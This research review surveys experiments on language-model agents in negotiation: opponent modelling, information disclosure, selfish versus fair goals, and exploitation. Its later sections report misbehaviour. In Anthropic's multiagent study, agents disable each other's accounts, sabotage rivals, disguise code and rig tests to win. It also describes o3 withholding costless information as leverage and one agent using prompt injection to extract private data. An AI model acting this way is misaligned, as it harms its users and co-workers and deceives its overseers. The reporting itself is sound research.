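Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, use a language model to interpret what the parties say and a formula to estimate their preferences. They test the method on the six-party sports-complex game from LLM-Deliberation. In their version, 21 of the 720 possible deals meet the minimum scores of at least five parties, including the two with a veto, and only three meet the minimum scores of all six.

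An agent starts with a list of hypotheses about another party. Each hypothesis specifies how much weight the party gives every issue and which options it prefers. After each turn, the agent updates the probability of every hypothesis in four steps:

1. A language model reads the party's message and reduces it to a simple signal, such as "prefers this option" or "considers this issue important".
2. A formula calculates how likely that signal would be under each hypothesis. For a statement that an issue matters, the likelihood is the issue's share of the party's total weight.
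3. Another formula does the same for the party's offer. It assumes that parties start with demanding offers and gradually concede, so a hypothesis becomes more likely if it gives the offer about the value expected at that stage.
4. The agent multiplies the two likelihoods by the hypothesis's previous probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

In symbols, the update for a hypothesis h is

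P(h | offer, message) ∝ P(offer | h) × P(message | h) × P(h)

Suppose an agent thinks a trade union is equally likely to put 50% or 10% of its weight on jobs. If the union says jobs are important, the first hypothesis becomes five times as likely as the second, which raises its probability from 50% to 83%. If the union's latest offer is then twice as likely under the second hypothesis, the ratio falls to five to two, and the probability of the first hypothesis falls to 71%.

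Konishi and colleagues ran each method 500 times with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The table gives the results when all six agents used the same method.

| Method | Final deal satisfied all six parties | Final deal satisfied at least five |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 37% | 76% |
| Language model guesses the others' scores | 32% | 69% |
| Bayesian estimate from offers | 56% | 92% |
| Bayesian estimate from offers and messages | 62% | 89% |

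Most of the improvement came from estimating preferences from offers, a technique that predates language models. Adding the messages raised the share of deals that satisfied everyone by six percentage points but slightly lowered the share that satisfied at least five parties. Both changes are small enough that much of them could be due to chance. The gain was larger when every party estimated what the others wanted than when only the lead party used the full method, in which case 46% of deals satisfied everyone.

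More accurate estimates don't fully explain the better deals. Konishi and colleagues found that the lead party's average squared error in estimating the other parties' scores was 159 with the full method, 163 when the language model guessed the scores directly and 189 when the estimate came from offers alone. The direct guesses were nearly as accurate as the full method on average, yet they led to about half as many deals that satisfied everyone. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the full method did better because its errors were more evenly spread across the parties.

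Without any estimation, the agents proposed a deal acceptable to at least five parties at some point in 97% of runs, but only 76% of runs ended with one. In many of the failed runs, therefore, the agents had found an acceptable deal and then lost or overlooked it. As in the car negotiations, they had useful information that they did not use in the final offer.

The study measures how many parties can accept a deal, not the deal's total value, so it doesn't show whether the method recovers lost joint value. The method also assumes that the parties are broadly truthful. If the union in the example lied about how important jobs were to it, the formula would shift the estimate just as far in the wrong direction. Konishi and colleagues suggest giving less weight to a party's messages when they conflict with its offers. This would make such a lie less effective, but it would also slow learning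 from honest parties whose offers are hard to interpret.

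## Do agents make better deals when they know each other's preferences?

Agents that have to infer each other's preferences from a conversation often get them wrong. A market designer could avoid the problem by telling each agent what the other wants. A rough idea of the other side's preferences can help agents find better trades. Exact figures help some models further but lead others to demand more for themselves, which can leave the two sides with less in total.

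### Finding gains and claiming them

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in three kinds of market and varied what each agent knew about the others. In the main experiments, every agent in a market was a copy of the same model.

Agents can use information for value discovery, which means finding deals that benefit both sides, or for value capture, which means securing more of the gains for themselves. The same fact can serve both purposes. A buyer's agent needs to know that its user hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000, but a seller's agent that learns the $1,000 limit knows how far it can push the price.

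The agents had one of three levels of information:

| | Trading goods | Bargaining over a price | Double auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | Own values | Own value or cost | Own value or cost |
| Coarse | Also how the other agent ranks the goods | Also that some price benefits both | Also the order of buyers by value and of sellers by cost |
| Full | Also the other agent's exact values | Also the other agent's exact value or cost | Also everyone's exact values and costs |

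"Coarse" information therefore reveals preferences in the first market but only that a deal is possible in the second.

Three measures distinguish the deals that agents propose from the deals they make. Q is the score of the best proposed offer that would leave both sides at least as well off as no deal. W is the score of the final outcome. Both range from 0 (no trade) to 1 (the best possible result). L = Q − W is the value that the agents identified but failed to realise.

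### An extractive counteroffer

In the trading market, agent A starts with several units of one good and a single unit of another, and agent B has the reverse. Each prefers the good the other has more of. They can send eight messages in total and swap any whole number of units.

Suppose agent A can offer two units of X, and agent B can offer two units of Y. Agent A values X at 1 per unit and Y at 3. Agent B values X at 4 and Y at 1.

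| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives two X for two Y | 6 − 2 = 4 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 10 |
| A gives one X for two Y | 6 − 1 = 5 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 7 |

Suppose B proposes the first trade and A replies with the second. A's reply is an extractive counteroffer, which raises A's gain but lowers B's gain and the total gain. B still does better by accepting than by walking away. If B accepts, Q is 1, W is 0.7 and L is 0.3.

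A can find the first trade from B's ranking alone, because the ranking shows that B prefers X to Y. But A can't tell from the ranking whether B would accept the second trade, which benefits B only if B values X more than twice as much as Y. In a market this simple, exact values are therefore useful mainly for capture.

The table shows how much of the maximum total gain four of the models achieved, averaged over 90 markets.

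| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 also did worse with full information, while the older Grok 4.3 did better. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 had already found nearly all the gains using the rankings, so exact values could add little. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had missed more than a quarter of the gains, so they had more room to improve.

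Full information also led GPT-6 Sol agents to make more extractive counteroffers in markets where B had more room for them. They made 0.63 per negotiation with coarse information and 1.50 with full information. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total and A's fell by 22.5%, so A lost about twice as much as B gained and the total fell. GPT-6 Luna agents also made more extractive counteroffers with full information, but their total gains still rose because they found better trades.

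### What the markets show about preference overlap

Erdogan and colleagues divided the 90 markets into three equal groups. Agent A has more room for extractive offers in the first group, agent B has more in the second, and they have equal room in the third. The difference comes from how strongly each agent prefers one good to the other. Each agent's values for the two goods add up to 100, so a strong preference might be 95 against 5 and a mild one 55 against 45.

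The agent with the milder preference can demand more from the other. Suppose each agent has six units to offer. If they swap everything, the agent with the milder preference gains 60 and the other gains 540. If the agent with the milder preference instead gives only one unit for the other's six, it gains 285. The other agent still gains 65, so it has a reason to accept, although their combined gain falls from 600 to 350.

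Comparing these groups can't show whether more preference overlap helps or hurts, because they all have the same overlap on average. In every market of the two unequal groups, a unit of either good is worth 50 points more to one agent than to the other. In the equal group, this gap ranges from 10 to 90 points and also averages 50. The groups differ in which side has the stronger preference.

Exact information about the other agent's preferences was safer when both agents had the same room to extract value. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 did worse with it in all three groups, while GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 did better in all three. Gemini 3.7 Flash benefited only in the equal group. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with one another, and full information had its best effect in the equal group for all six pairings. On average across the pairings,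 it raised total gains by 9 percentage points in that group and by less than 1 point in each of the others.

The two agents also rank the goods in opposite orders in all these markets, which makes a ranking unusually informative. Suppose instead that A values X at 45 and Y at 55, while B values X at 5 and Y at 95. Both prefer Y, but they can still trade. If A gives B one Y for two X, A gains 35 and B gains 85. They couldn't identify this trade from their rankings alone, because finding it requires some idea of how strongly each agent prefers Y. Exact values should therefore be more useful for finding trades when both agents rank the goods the same way, but this is an inference, because the experiment contains no such markets.

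### When both sides know the other's limit

In the bargaining market, a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of one item. Erdogan and colleagues score the result with the normalised Nash product, which is 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal.

With six messages, seven of the ten models scored higher with full information than with coarse information. GPT-6 Sol rose from 0.71 to 0.83. GPT-5.1 fell from 0.77 to 0.57, and Grok 4.7 fell from 0.71 to 0.17.

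Grok 4.7's score was low because its agents divided value much less evenly than before, and the average score among completed deals dropped from 0.89 to 0.17. The agents created more value overall, since their agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%. They also knew of fairer deals, as Q rose from 0.79 to 0.97.

The rules help explain these splits. The last message can only accept or reject, so the agent that speaks first also makes the last offer. A responder that cares only about its own money should accept any gain at that point, however small. If the first speaker knows the responder's limit, it can demand nearly everything with little risk. Grok 4.7 sellers with full information took 98.7% of the surplus when they spoke first and 17.4% when they spoke second. Selfish, rational bargainers would produce a similar pattern.

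GPT-5.1 agents also waited longer to settle. With full information, 17 of 30 negotiations reached the last possible offer, compared with 5 of 30 with coarse information. In 13 of those 17, the agent demanded more than it had in its previous offer.

Full information helped most when there was little to divide. When the surplus was $15 or less, all six pairings of different models scored 0.08 to 0.78 higher with full information. When it was above $35, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 scored 0.13 to 0.28 lower with full information. This pattern is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, since hidden values hinder deals most when the surplus is small. When the surplus is large, agents can usually find an acceptable price without knowing each other's exact values, and knowing them mostly affects how they split the surplus.

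### Why auction trades fail

The double auction has three buyers and three sellers, each trading one unit. All six name a price at the same time and can't change it. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Trading stops at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price.

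Suppose a buyer values an item at $90 and the seller's cost is $40. If the buyer bids $65 and the seller asks for $60, they trade at the midpoint, $62.50. Now suppose each knows the other's limit. The buyer might bid $45 and the seller might ask for $85, each knowing that the other would still profit at that price. But because the bid is below the ask, they don't trade, and they lose the $50 they could have gained between them.

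| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The figures are shares of the maximum total gain. Nine of the ten models did worse with full information, and so did all six pairings of different models. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, since Q stayed above 99% for every model. The losses came from the prices, because with full information sellers asked for prices further above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

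The effect of full information also depended on the size of the possible gains. When the least valuable profitable trade was worth $35 to $50, nine models completed fewer trades with full information and Claude Sonnet 5 completed the same number. When that trade was worth only $2 to $8, several models completed more. This is probably because exact figures help agents with little to divide see how close to their own limits they must go, while a wide gap lets both sides ask for too much.

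### More goods and longer conversations

Knowing exact values helps agents more when good trades are harder to find. Erdogan and colleagues extended the trading market from two goods to ten. With full rather than coarse information, all ten models proposed better trades, and nine achieved higher total gains. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum, although it had done worse with full information in the two-good markets.

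With two goods, the best trade is always to swap everything that the other side prefers. With ten goods, swapping every good that one side has more of achieves only 43% to 72% of the maximum, because some goods are worth more to the agent that already has them. Rankings don't reliably identify those goods, since two agents can rank a good equally high and still value it very differently. The ten-good test used only six underlying markets, each run twice with the names of the goods swapped.

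Conversation can partly replace disclosure of preferences. When the message limit rose from two to twelve, GPT-5.1's total gains increased by 30.6 percentage points if the agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points if they knew everyone's values. Eight of the ten models showed the same pattern. But agents can't verify what they hear, and even the agents that Li and colleagues told to be truthful missed much of the joint value.

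Longer conversations can also limit capture. In price bargaining with full information, Claude Opus 5.5's average score among completed deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. With six messages, the first speaker still made the last offer, but the responder had time to make offers too.

### Selfish instructions and different rules

Erdogan and colleagues told each agent in the trading market that its sole objective was its own utility and that the other side's utility mattered only for predicting what it would accept. They also told agents not to accept an offer merely because it was profitable, and to look for a better counteroffer that the other side would probably accept. An agent that followed these instructions carefully would demand more for itself once it knew the other side's exact values. Agents representing people who want a fair deal or a lasting relationship might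 use the same information differently. All models ran at low reasoning effort, and the reported margins of error don't include the variation between repeated runs of the same market.

Other experiments support coarse disclosure, though none repeats the comparison between rankings and exact values. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, giving two copies of DeepSeek-R1 ranked summaries of each other's preferences raised the combined score of completed deals from 1.05 to 1.12 and lowered the failure rate from 11% to 8%. If failures count as zero, the combined score rose from 0.94 to 1.03. Qwen3-235B's combined score, calculated the same way, rose from 0.95 to 0.99 in one batch and fell from 1.05 to 1.01 in another.

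Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, found that the effect of knowing the other side's preferences depends on what the information is about. Their benchmark has more than 80,000 games between 13 models from 2024 and 2025. In price negotiations, telling each side what the item was worth to the other raised efficiency by about 7 to 13 percentage points. Some of these games had no price that suited both sides, so the information also helped agents avoid bad trades. In games where agents divided a fixed sum, telling them how much the other side lost from delay lowered efficiency by 1 to 3 percentage points. That information could not reveal a better trade, because the sum was fixed.

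Agents with full information sometimes split the gains almost evenly. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), copies of five recent models bargained over cheap groceries. Both agents named a price in each of up to six rounds and traded at the midpoint once the buyer's offer reached the seller's. When both knew each other's limits, the buyers took 50% to 56% of the surplus, depending on the model. Neither side had the last offer under these rules, which may be why GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 split the gains much more evenly than GPT-5.1 did in the other experiment.

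When only one side knew the other's limit, the uninformed side did better with all five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers took 52% of the surplus when both sides were informed and 70% when only the seller was. Uninformed agents opened with a price beyond the other side's limit in about two-thirds of trials, while informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more. Erdogan and colleagues found the reverse in double auctions, where giving exact figures to one side raised its share of the gains with all four models they tested. The different rules may explain the different results, since an agent has little chance to concede in a one-round auction.

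Keeping limits private also did little to prevent agreement. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report deal rates of at least 97.5% at every level of information. Each of their markets had a price that both sides could accept and work out for themselves, which made deadlock unlikely. The supply-chain agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also nearly always agreed, although only the buyer knew the demand.

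In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, when only some of the companies shared information, the benefits were comparable to those of full transparency. This result supports limited disclosure in general, but not sharing rankings specifically.

### Telling a mediator instead

A mediator can use each agent's exact preferences to find a good deal without revealing them to the other. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models in 30 of the two-good markets. A third copy of the model proposed a trade meant to maximise total gains, and the trade took effect only if both agents privately accepted it.

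The mediator came close to the maximum when it had exact values, whereas agents negotiating directly did better with rankings than with exact values. With rankings or no information, direct negotiation beat the mediator, because the agents could ask questions and make counteroffers while the mediator had to guess. The mediator also had a different goal from the agents, so its success with exact values may be due as much to that goal as to keeping the values private.

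Real people would have to reveal their preferences to the mediator first. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a way to make this safer by bringing in a mediator only after the two sides have a deal. For example, a buyer who needs a web domain for an upcoming launch has a reason to hide the deadline while negotiating the price. Once they agree on a price, the buyer can reveal the deadline without risking a higher one, because the original deal stands unless both sides accept a new deal.

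In one experiment, pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. For about half of the pairs, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side in private and proposed a revised contract. Both sides accepted the revision in 65 of 75 pairs. The revisions left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and added terms such as payment timing and help with the transfer. People in the mediated pairs rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for those without a mediator.

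Earlier software had much less success. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2016 study in which only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it afterwards. That system relied on preferences people had stated before negotiating and required them to reopen talks with the other side. The new result is also limited because the participants had no points tables and Yang and Nyarko could not measure how much joint value the revisions added. Some of the extra satisfaction may also come from the attention of being interviewed or from hearing that the new contract was good for both sides.

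A mediator should be able to add more when the two sides have more issues to trade, because they have more to gain from a good suggestion. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) provides some direct evidence by comparing AI and human mediators in disputes between buyers and sellers whose preferences left more or less room for trade-offs. Sellers gained more from having an AI mediator instead of a human one when there was more room (p = 0.04). The AI mediators also suggested trade-offs more often than the human ones, which may explain the difference.

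## Do agents with narrow or selfish goals make worse deals?

Agents that care only about their own payoff can reach deals about as good as those of fair-minded agents, but they have to learn that refusing to compromise may leave them with nothing. In an early experiment, selfish agents that hadn't learned this often deadlocked with each other. Newer models usually reach a deal even when instructed to be selfish. No study seems to have directly tested whether the number of issues an agent cares about affects its deals.

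### Three kinds of narrow goal

Three different things can make a goal look narrow, and an agent may have any one of them without the others:

- The goal may cover only one issue. An agent told to get a low price ignores the delivery date, even if its user cares about it.
- The goal may cover only the agent's own payoff. Such an agent can weigh ten issues and trade between them, but it gives no weight to what the other side gets.
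- The goal may have no limit. Nothing tells the agent when it has enough, or when the cost to others is too high to continue.

Agents in this research usually care only about their own payoff. In New Recruit and most other points-based exercises, researchers tell each agent to maximise its own score, and the agents still reach deals at high rates, so selfish instructions don't prevent agreement. To find out whether selfishness makes deals worse, researchers have to compare selfish agents with others.

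### Training agents to be selfish or fair

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, made this comparison in Deal or No Deal, the game of books, hats and balls. Their agents were neural networks far smaller than today's language models. They first trained a network to imitate human conversations, then improved copies of it through practice negotiations, with a reward for each deal. If x is the agent's points and y is its partner's, the two rewards were

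selfish: x

fair: x − 0.75 |x − y|

Each agent practised against the imitator, a selfish agent or a fair agent, which made six combinations. About 100 people then negotiated with each of the six. Failed negotiations count as zero points in the table.

| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5% |
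| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6% |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5% |
| Selfish | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 20% |
| Selfish | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 10% |

The fair agents did better on average, with a total of 11.67 points compared with 10.72 for the selfish ones. The selfish agents earned more from the deals they completed, but lost this advantage because people walked away from them more often.

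The selfish agent that had practised against another selfish agent was the exception. It had the highest total of all six, though its small lead over the best fair agent could be due to chance. Chawla and colleagues attribute its success to its practice partner. About 80% of the human conversations ended in agreement, so the agent that imitated them had learned to accept almost anything. An agent that practised against this imitator never needed to concede, and the same demands earned it nothing against a stubborn partner.

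Because the fair reward penalizes unequal scores, it can also lead an agent to prefer a deal that is worse for both sides. In one conversation, a person who wanted only the book got it and scored 10 points, while the selfish agent took the ball and two hats for 7. The fair reward for that deal would be 7 − 0.75 × 3 = 4.75, less than the 5 for a deal worth 5 points to each side. This preference may help explain why completed deals were worth more with the best selfish agent (13.39 points) than with any fair one (12.01 to 12.67).

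Chawla and colleagues also had the agents negotiate with each other. The selfish agents that had never practised against a stubborn partner did well at the expense of fair agents. When two of these selfish agents negotiated, they often ran out of turns, and their average scores were extremely low.

In one such game, the first agent valued hats at 3 points each and balls at 1, and the second valued them the other way round. There were two of each, so an easy trade would have given each agent 6 points. There was also a book, worth 2 points to either agent. They argued over the book until they reached the turn limit, and both scored zero. In the last message, the second agent offered to give up everything else for the book, which would have left it with only 2 points. The deadlock came from poor judgement about what the items were worth as well as from selfishness.

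### Telling a language model to be greedy

Researchers can vary how selfish a language model agent is by changing its prompt. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025), one agent proposed how to split $10 and another accepted or rejected the offer, for up to five rounds. Both got nothing if they never agreed. Each agent had instructions to be greedy, fair or selfless, and six models from 2024 and early 2025 played 2,700 games across the nine pairings of these instructions.

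Two fair agents always agreed, almost always on the first offer. Two greedy agents agreed in 93.7% of games, the third-highest rate of the nine. Any split was better than no deal, so the other 6% were deadlocks. Greedy instructions caused some failures, but far fewer than the selfish reward caused in the older networks.

The models were also less greedy than instructed. Proposers told to be greedy nearly always opened with a greedy offer, but they ended up with 60% to 64% of the money on average, while the researchers had expected at least 70%. Yadav, Lan and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative weakens the effect of such instructions. They did not compare the models with versions that lacked this training, so the explanation is untested. The game also has only one issue, on which the agents' interests are opposed, so it can't show whether greed makes agents miss trades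 that would benefit both.

A selfish prompt has a clear effect when nobody can refuse the split. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), models chose between fixed ways of dividing money. Models told "You only care about your own payoff" generally took the option that paid them most, and those told to care about the total payoff generally chose the option with the highest total.

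Newer models can reach very good deals when instructed to be selfish, as GPT-6 Sol agents did in Erdogan and colleagues' trading markets when they knew each other's rankings. The researchers didn't run the same markets with fair-minded agents, so a less selfish pair might have done as well or better. In Project Deal, Anthropic's December 2025 market, instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on results.

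An agent's manner can also affect its deals, though a friendly agent may still have a selfish goal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large competition between prompts that people had written for negotiating agents. A language model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised dominance, and the researchers scored warmth too. Dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they made, but dominance had no significant effect on other outcomes. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, warmth was consistently associated with better outcomes. People who write warm prompts may also write better prompts in other ways, so these correlations don't prove that warmth caused the better outcomes.

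Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), two of the competition's researchers, have since proposed a more direct test in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*. They suggest setting an agent's warmth and dominance separately, then comparing negotiations over a fixed amount with negotiations that allow joint gains. A human study they cite gives some reason to expect a difference. In that study, agreeable and outgoing people did worse when dividing a fixed amount but not when both sides could gain.

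### The same selfish goal, pursued in different ways

Agents with the same selfish goal can still bargain very differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that estimate the other players' values and update the estimates after every response). All three tried to make as much money as possible for themselves.

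Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has its own private value for each other colour, between $0.10 and $1.00. If one player values blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, both can gain by trading blue for green. Each player makes three proposals, which the others can only accept or reject. If both accept, the software picks one of them at random to make the trade.

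The researchers ran 144 games with 216 people, then repeated them with each group made up of one kind of agent. The last two columns of the table cover accepted trades in the games with three colours.

| Players | Share of possible gains (2, 3 and 4 colours) | Proposer's average gain per trade | Chips offered per chip requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74%, 80%, 73% | $3.17 | 0.94 |
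| People | 60%, 59%, 54% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 69%, 62%, 54% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42%, 42%, 37% | $0.33 | 1.39 |

The Bayesian agents proposed whatever trade had the highest expected profit for themselves. Other players often refused, but these groups still achieved the largest total gains. A refusal used up only one turn, and everyone learned something from it about the other players' values. The Bayesian agents also accepted any trade that left them even slightly better off. The selfish agents in Deal or No Deal, by contrast, held out for more until they ran out of time. Greedy proposals may do little harm if the agents receiving them are willing to accept small gains.

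People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered. Qian and colleagues see this as a fairness norm, and many participants mentioned fairness or mutual benefit when describing their strategies. It could also be a way to avoid difficult calculations, since equal numbers of chips aren't necessarily equal in value.

The language models tended to give more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one. Some of their proposals would have lost them money, although the prompt prohibited such offers. Other copies of the same model readily accepted these generous trades. GPT-4o's groups therefore earned about as much as the human groups, but its agents often gave away chips early that they could have used for better trades later.

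The experiment holds the selfish goal constant, so it can show how much depends on the agent's strategy but not how selfish agents compare with fair ones. The players couldn't talk, the groups were never mixed, and both language models date from 2024.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents with a shared goal cooperate easily, as they should if selfishness were the main obstacle. They told ten copies of a model to maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory shows which agent holds each piece. Sending information is free and the sender keeps a copy, so an agent never loses anything by helping.

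An agent plays perfectly if it asks for everything it needs, answers every request and submits its tasks promptly. Ten such agents complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The researchers compared eight models, mostly from 2025, against that standard. They also ran versions in which software either made all the requests or answered them. If the agents still do badly when software makes the requests, they probably aren't sharing. The table shows five of the eight models.

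| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the tasks, because it reached 95% when software answered the requests. Without that software, it often withheld information and treated it as something to trade. One of its private notes called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The researchers searched the agents' notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting their own tasks first, and found them in 39.3% of o3's notes but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

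The explanation fits o3-mini less well. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and almost never wrote about leverage, yet its output fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests automatically. The automatic requests must have disrupted its work in some other way, perhaps by sending it too many messages.

A bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information sent, a tenth of the payment for a task, helped o3 most, nearly tripling its output to about half of the maximum. Spelling out the best policy (ask for what you need, answer requests, submit at once) raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's.

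The agents weren't negotiating a contract, so this is indirect evidence about deals, but it shows that compatible goals aren't enough if an agent treats a shared interest as a conflict. Good intentions towards the group can also fail in an actual negotiation, as they often did in Wu and colleagues' tests when the partner threatened to leave.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same piece of server software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The server could use only one version, so their instructions conflicted directly. The instructions also included no guidance on what to do if someone got in the way.

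With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and recorded whether each ended by force (all but one agent gave up), ended in a truce or never settled. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had locked the others out before changing course.

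The agents tended to make peace once they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They then removed the harmful code, explained the problem and asked a person to decide. If the agents cared only about their assigned languages, they would gain little from a truce, because at most one of them could succeed. The truce makes more sense if they also consider what their users probably want, such as a working server and no sabotage. Anthropic makes a similar point about an agent told to buy shoes, which should understand that its user also cares about size and price.

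Some Mythos 5 agents instead resolved their disagreement by holding a contest to see which version performed best. In one case, the agent using the programming language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others accepted the result, although this meant abandoning their users' instructions.

These experiments come closest to testing goals without limits, but they vary the model rather than the goal. A direct test would give some agents a limit, such as an instruction to stop and ask if another agent objects, and compare them with agents that have no limit.

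### The missing test of single-issue agents

None of these experiments compares agents that care about one issue with agents that care about several. The person who wanted only the book was easy to satisfy, but one conversation can't show whether single-issue negotiators usually are. In theory, single-issue agents should do very well when they want different things and badly when they want the same thing.

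Researchers could test this with New Recruit by scoring deals on both users' full points tables but showing each agent only part of its own user's table. If both agents saw only the salary, they would have nothing to trade, and the other six terms would be left largely to chance. If the manager's agent saw only the start date and the candidate's agent saw only the vacation, they could agree at once. Comparing both cases with agents that see all seven terms would separate the effect of narrow goals from that of conflicting goals.

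Researchers could get a first indication from the existing Deal or No Deal data, in which some players have all ten points on one kind of item and others have them spread across all three. They could check whether players with concentrated values reach better deals, and whether this depends on what their partners want.

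## When does one agent take advantage of another?

A selfish agent can't exploit a partner that bargains as well as it does. Recent models rarely accept deals that lose them money, but stronger models still get better prices from weaker ones, and the people who lose out may not notice.

### What counts as exploitation

An uneven split of the surplus doesn't always mean that one agent bargained better than the other. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran between five models, OpenAI's o3 took 88.4% of the surplus when it sold to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. But o3 sellers also took 67.7% when the buyer was a copy of o3. Two copies have the same skill, so that imbalance must come from the seller's role and the way o3 plays each side. Self-play is therefore a better baseline than an even split. By that baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 21 percentage points of the surplus through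 weaker bargaining, rather than the 38 points implied by comparison with an even split.

A deal below an agent's reservation value is a clearer sign that the other side took advantage of it, because the agent would have done better to walk away. Even then, the other side may have done nothing wrong. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The buyer's agent got the usual $1,000 price down to $900 and accepted, which put the buyer $400 over budget.

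Deception matters only if it changes the deal. An agent may invent a rival offer, for example, but the other side may ignore it. Some tricks don't rely on persuasion. Colliander reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) that one agent in the competition behind *Advancing AI Negotiations* used prompt injection to try to make another reveal private information. A prompt injection is text that another model mistakes for instructions it should follow.

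### What a gap in skill costs

When price is the only issue, the more skilled agent gains money at the other's expense. In the earlier example with a price range of $60 to $100, a skilled seller who gets $90 instead of $80 gains $10 and the buyer loses $10. The surplus doesn't change unless the seller pushes so hard that the deal fails.

Tradeable issues are different because a skilled agent can increase the two sides' combined score. Suppose the customer from the earlier example puts 80 points on early delivery and 20 on late payment, while the supplier puts 20 on late delivery and 80 on early payment. Two unskilled agents might settle on the midpoint for both dates, which gives each side 50 points. A more skilled agent for the customer could propose early delivery, with payment three-quarters of the way to the supplier's preferred date. The customer would then get 85 points and the supplier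 60.

The supplier gets 10 points more than at the midpoint, though its 41% share of that total looks like exploitation. With a better agent, it could have held out for the earliest payment date, and each side would have had 80 points. A skilled agent can also get more for itself by shrinking the total, as happened with the extractive counteroffers in Erdogan and colleagues' trading markets.

In theory, then, a weaker agent should be at the greatest disadvantage when the issues are opposed and both sides weight them the same way. No study seems to have varied both the skill gap and the preference overlap, but PieArena provides an indirect comparison. Zhu and colleagues had students at an American business school negotiate with GPT-5 at the end of a semester-long negotiation course.

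In one exercise, each student sold a property to GPT-5, and they negotiated only the price. In a sample of 68 deals, balanced by who spoke first and whether GPT-5 had planning tools, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average. It took significantly more than the students whether or not it had the tools. In the other exercise, students negotiated seven terms of a job offer with GPT-5, which always had the planning tools. The students took 53.8% of the surplus in 40 balanced deals, a lead that could be due to chance.

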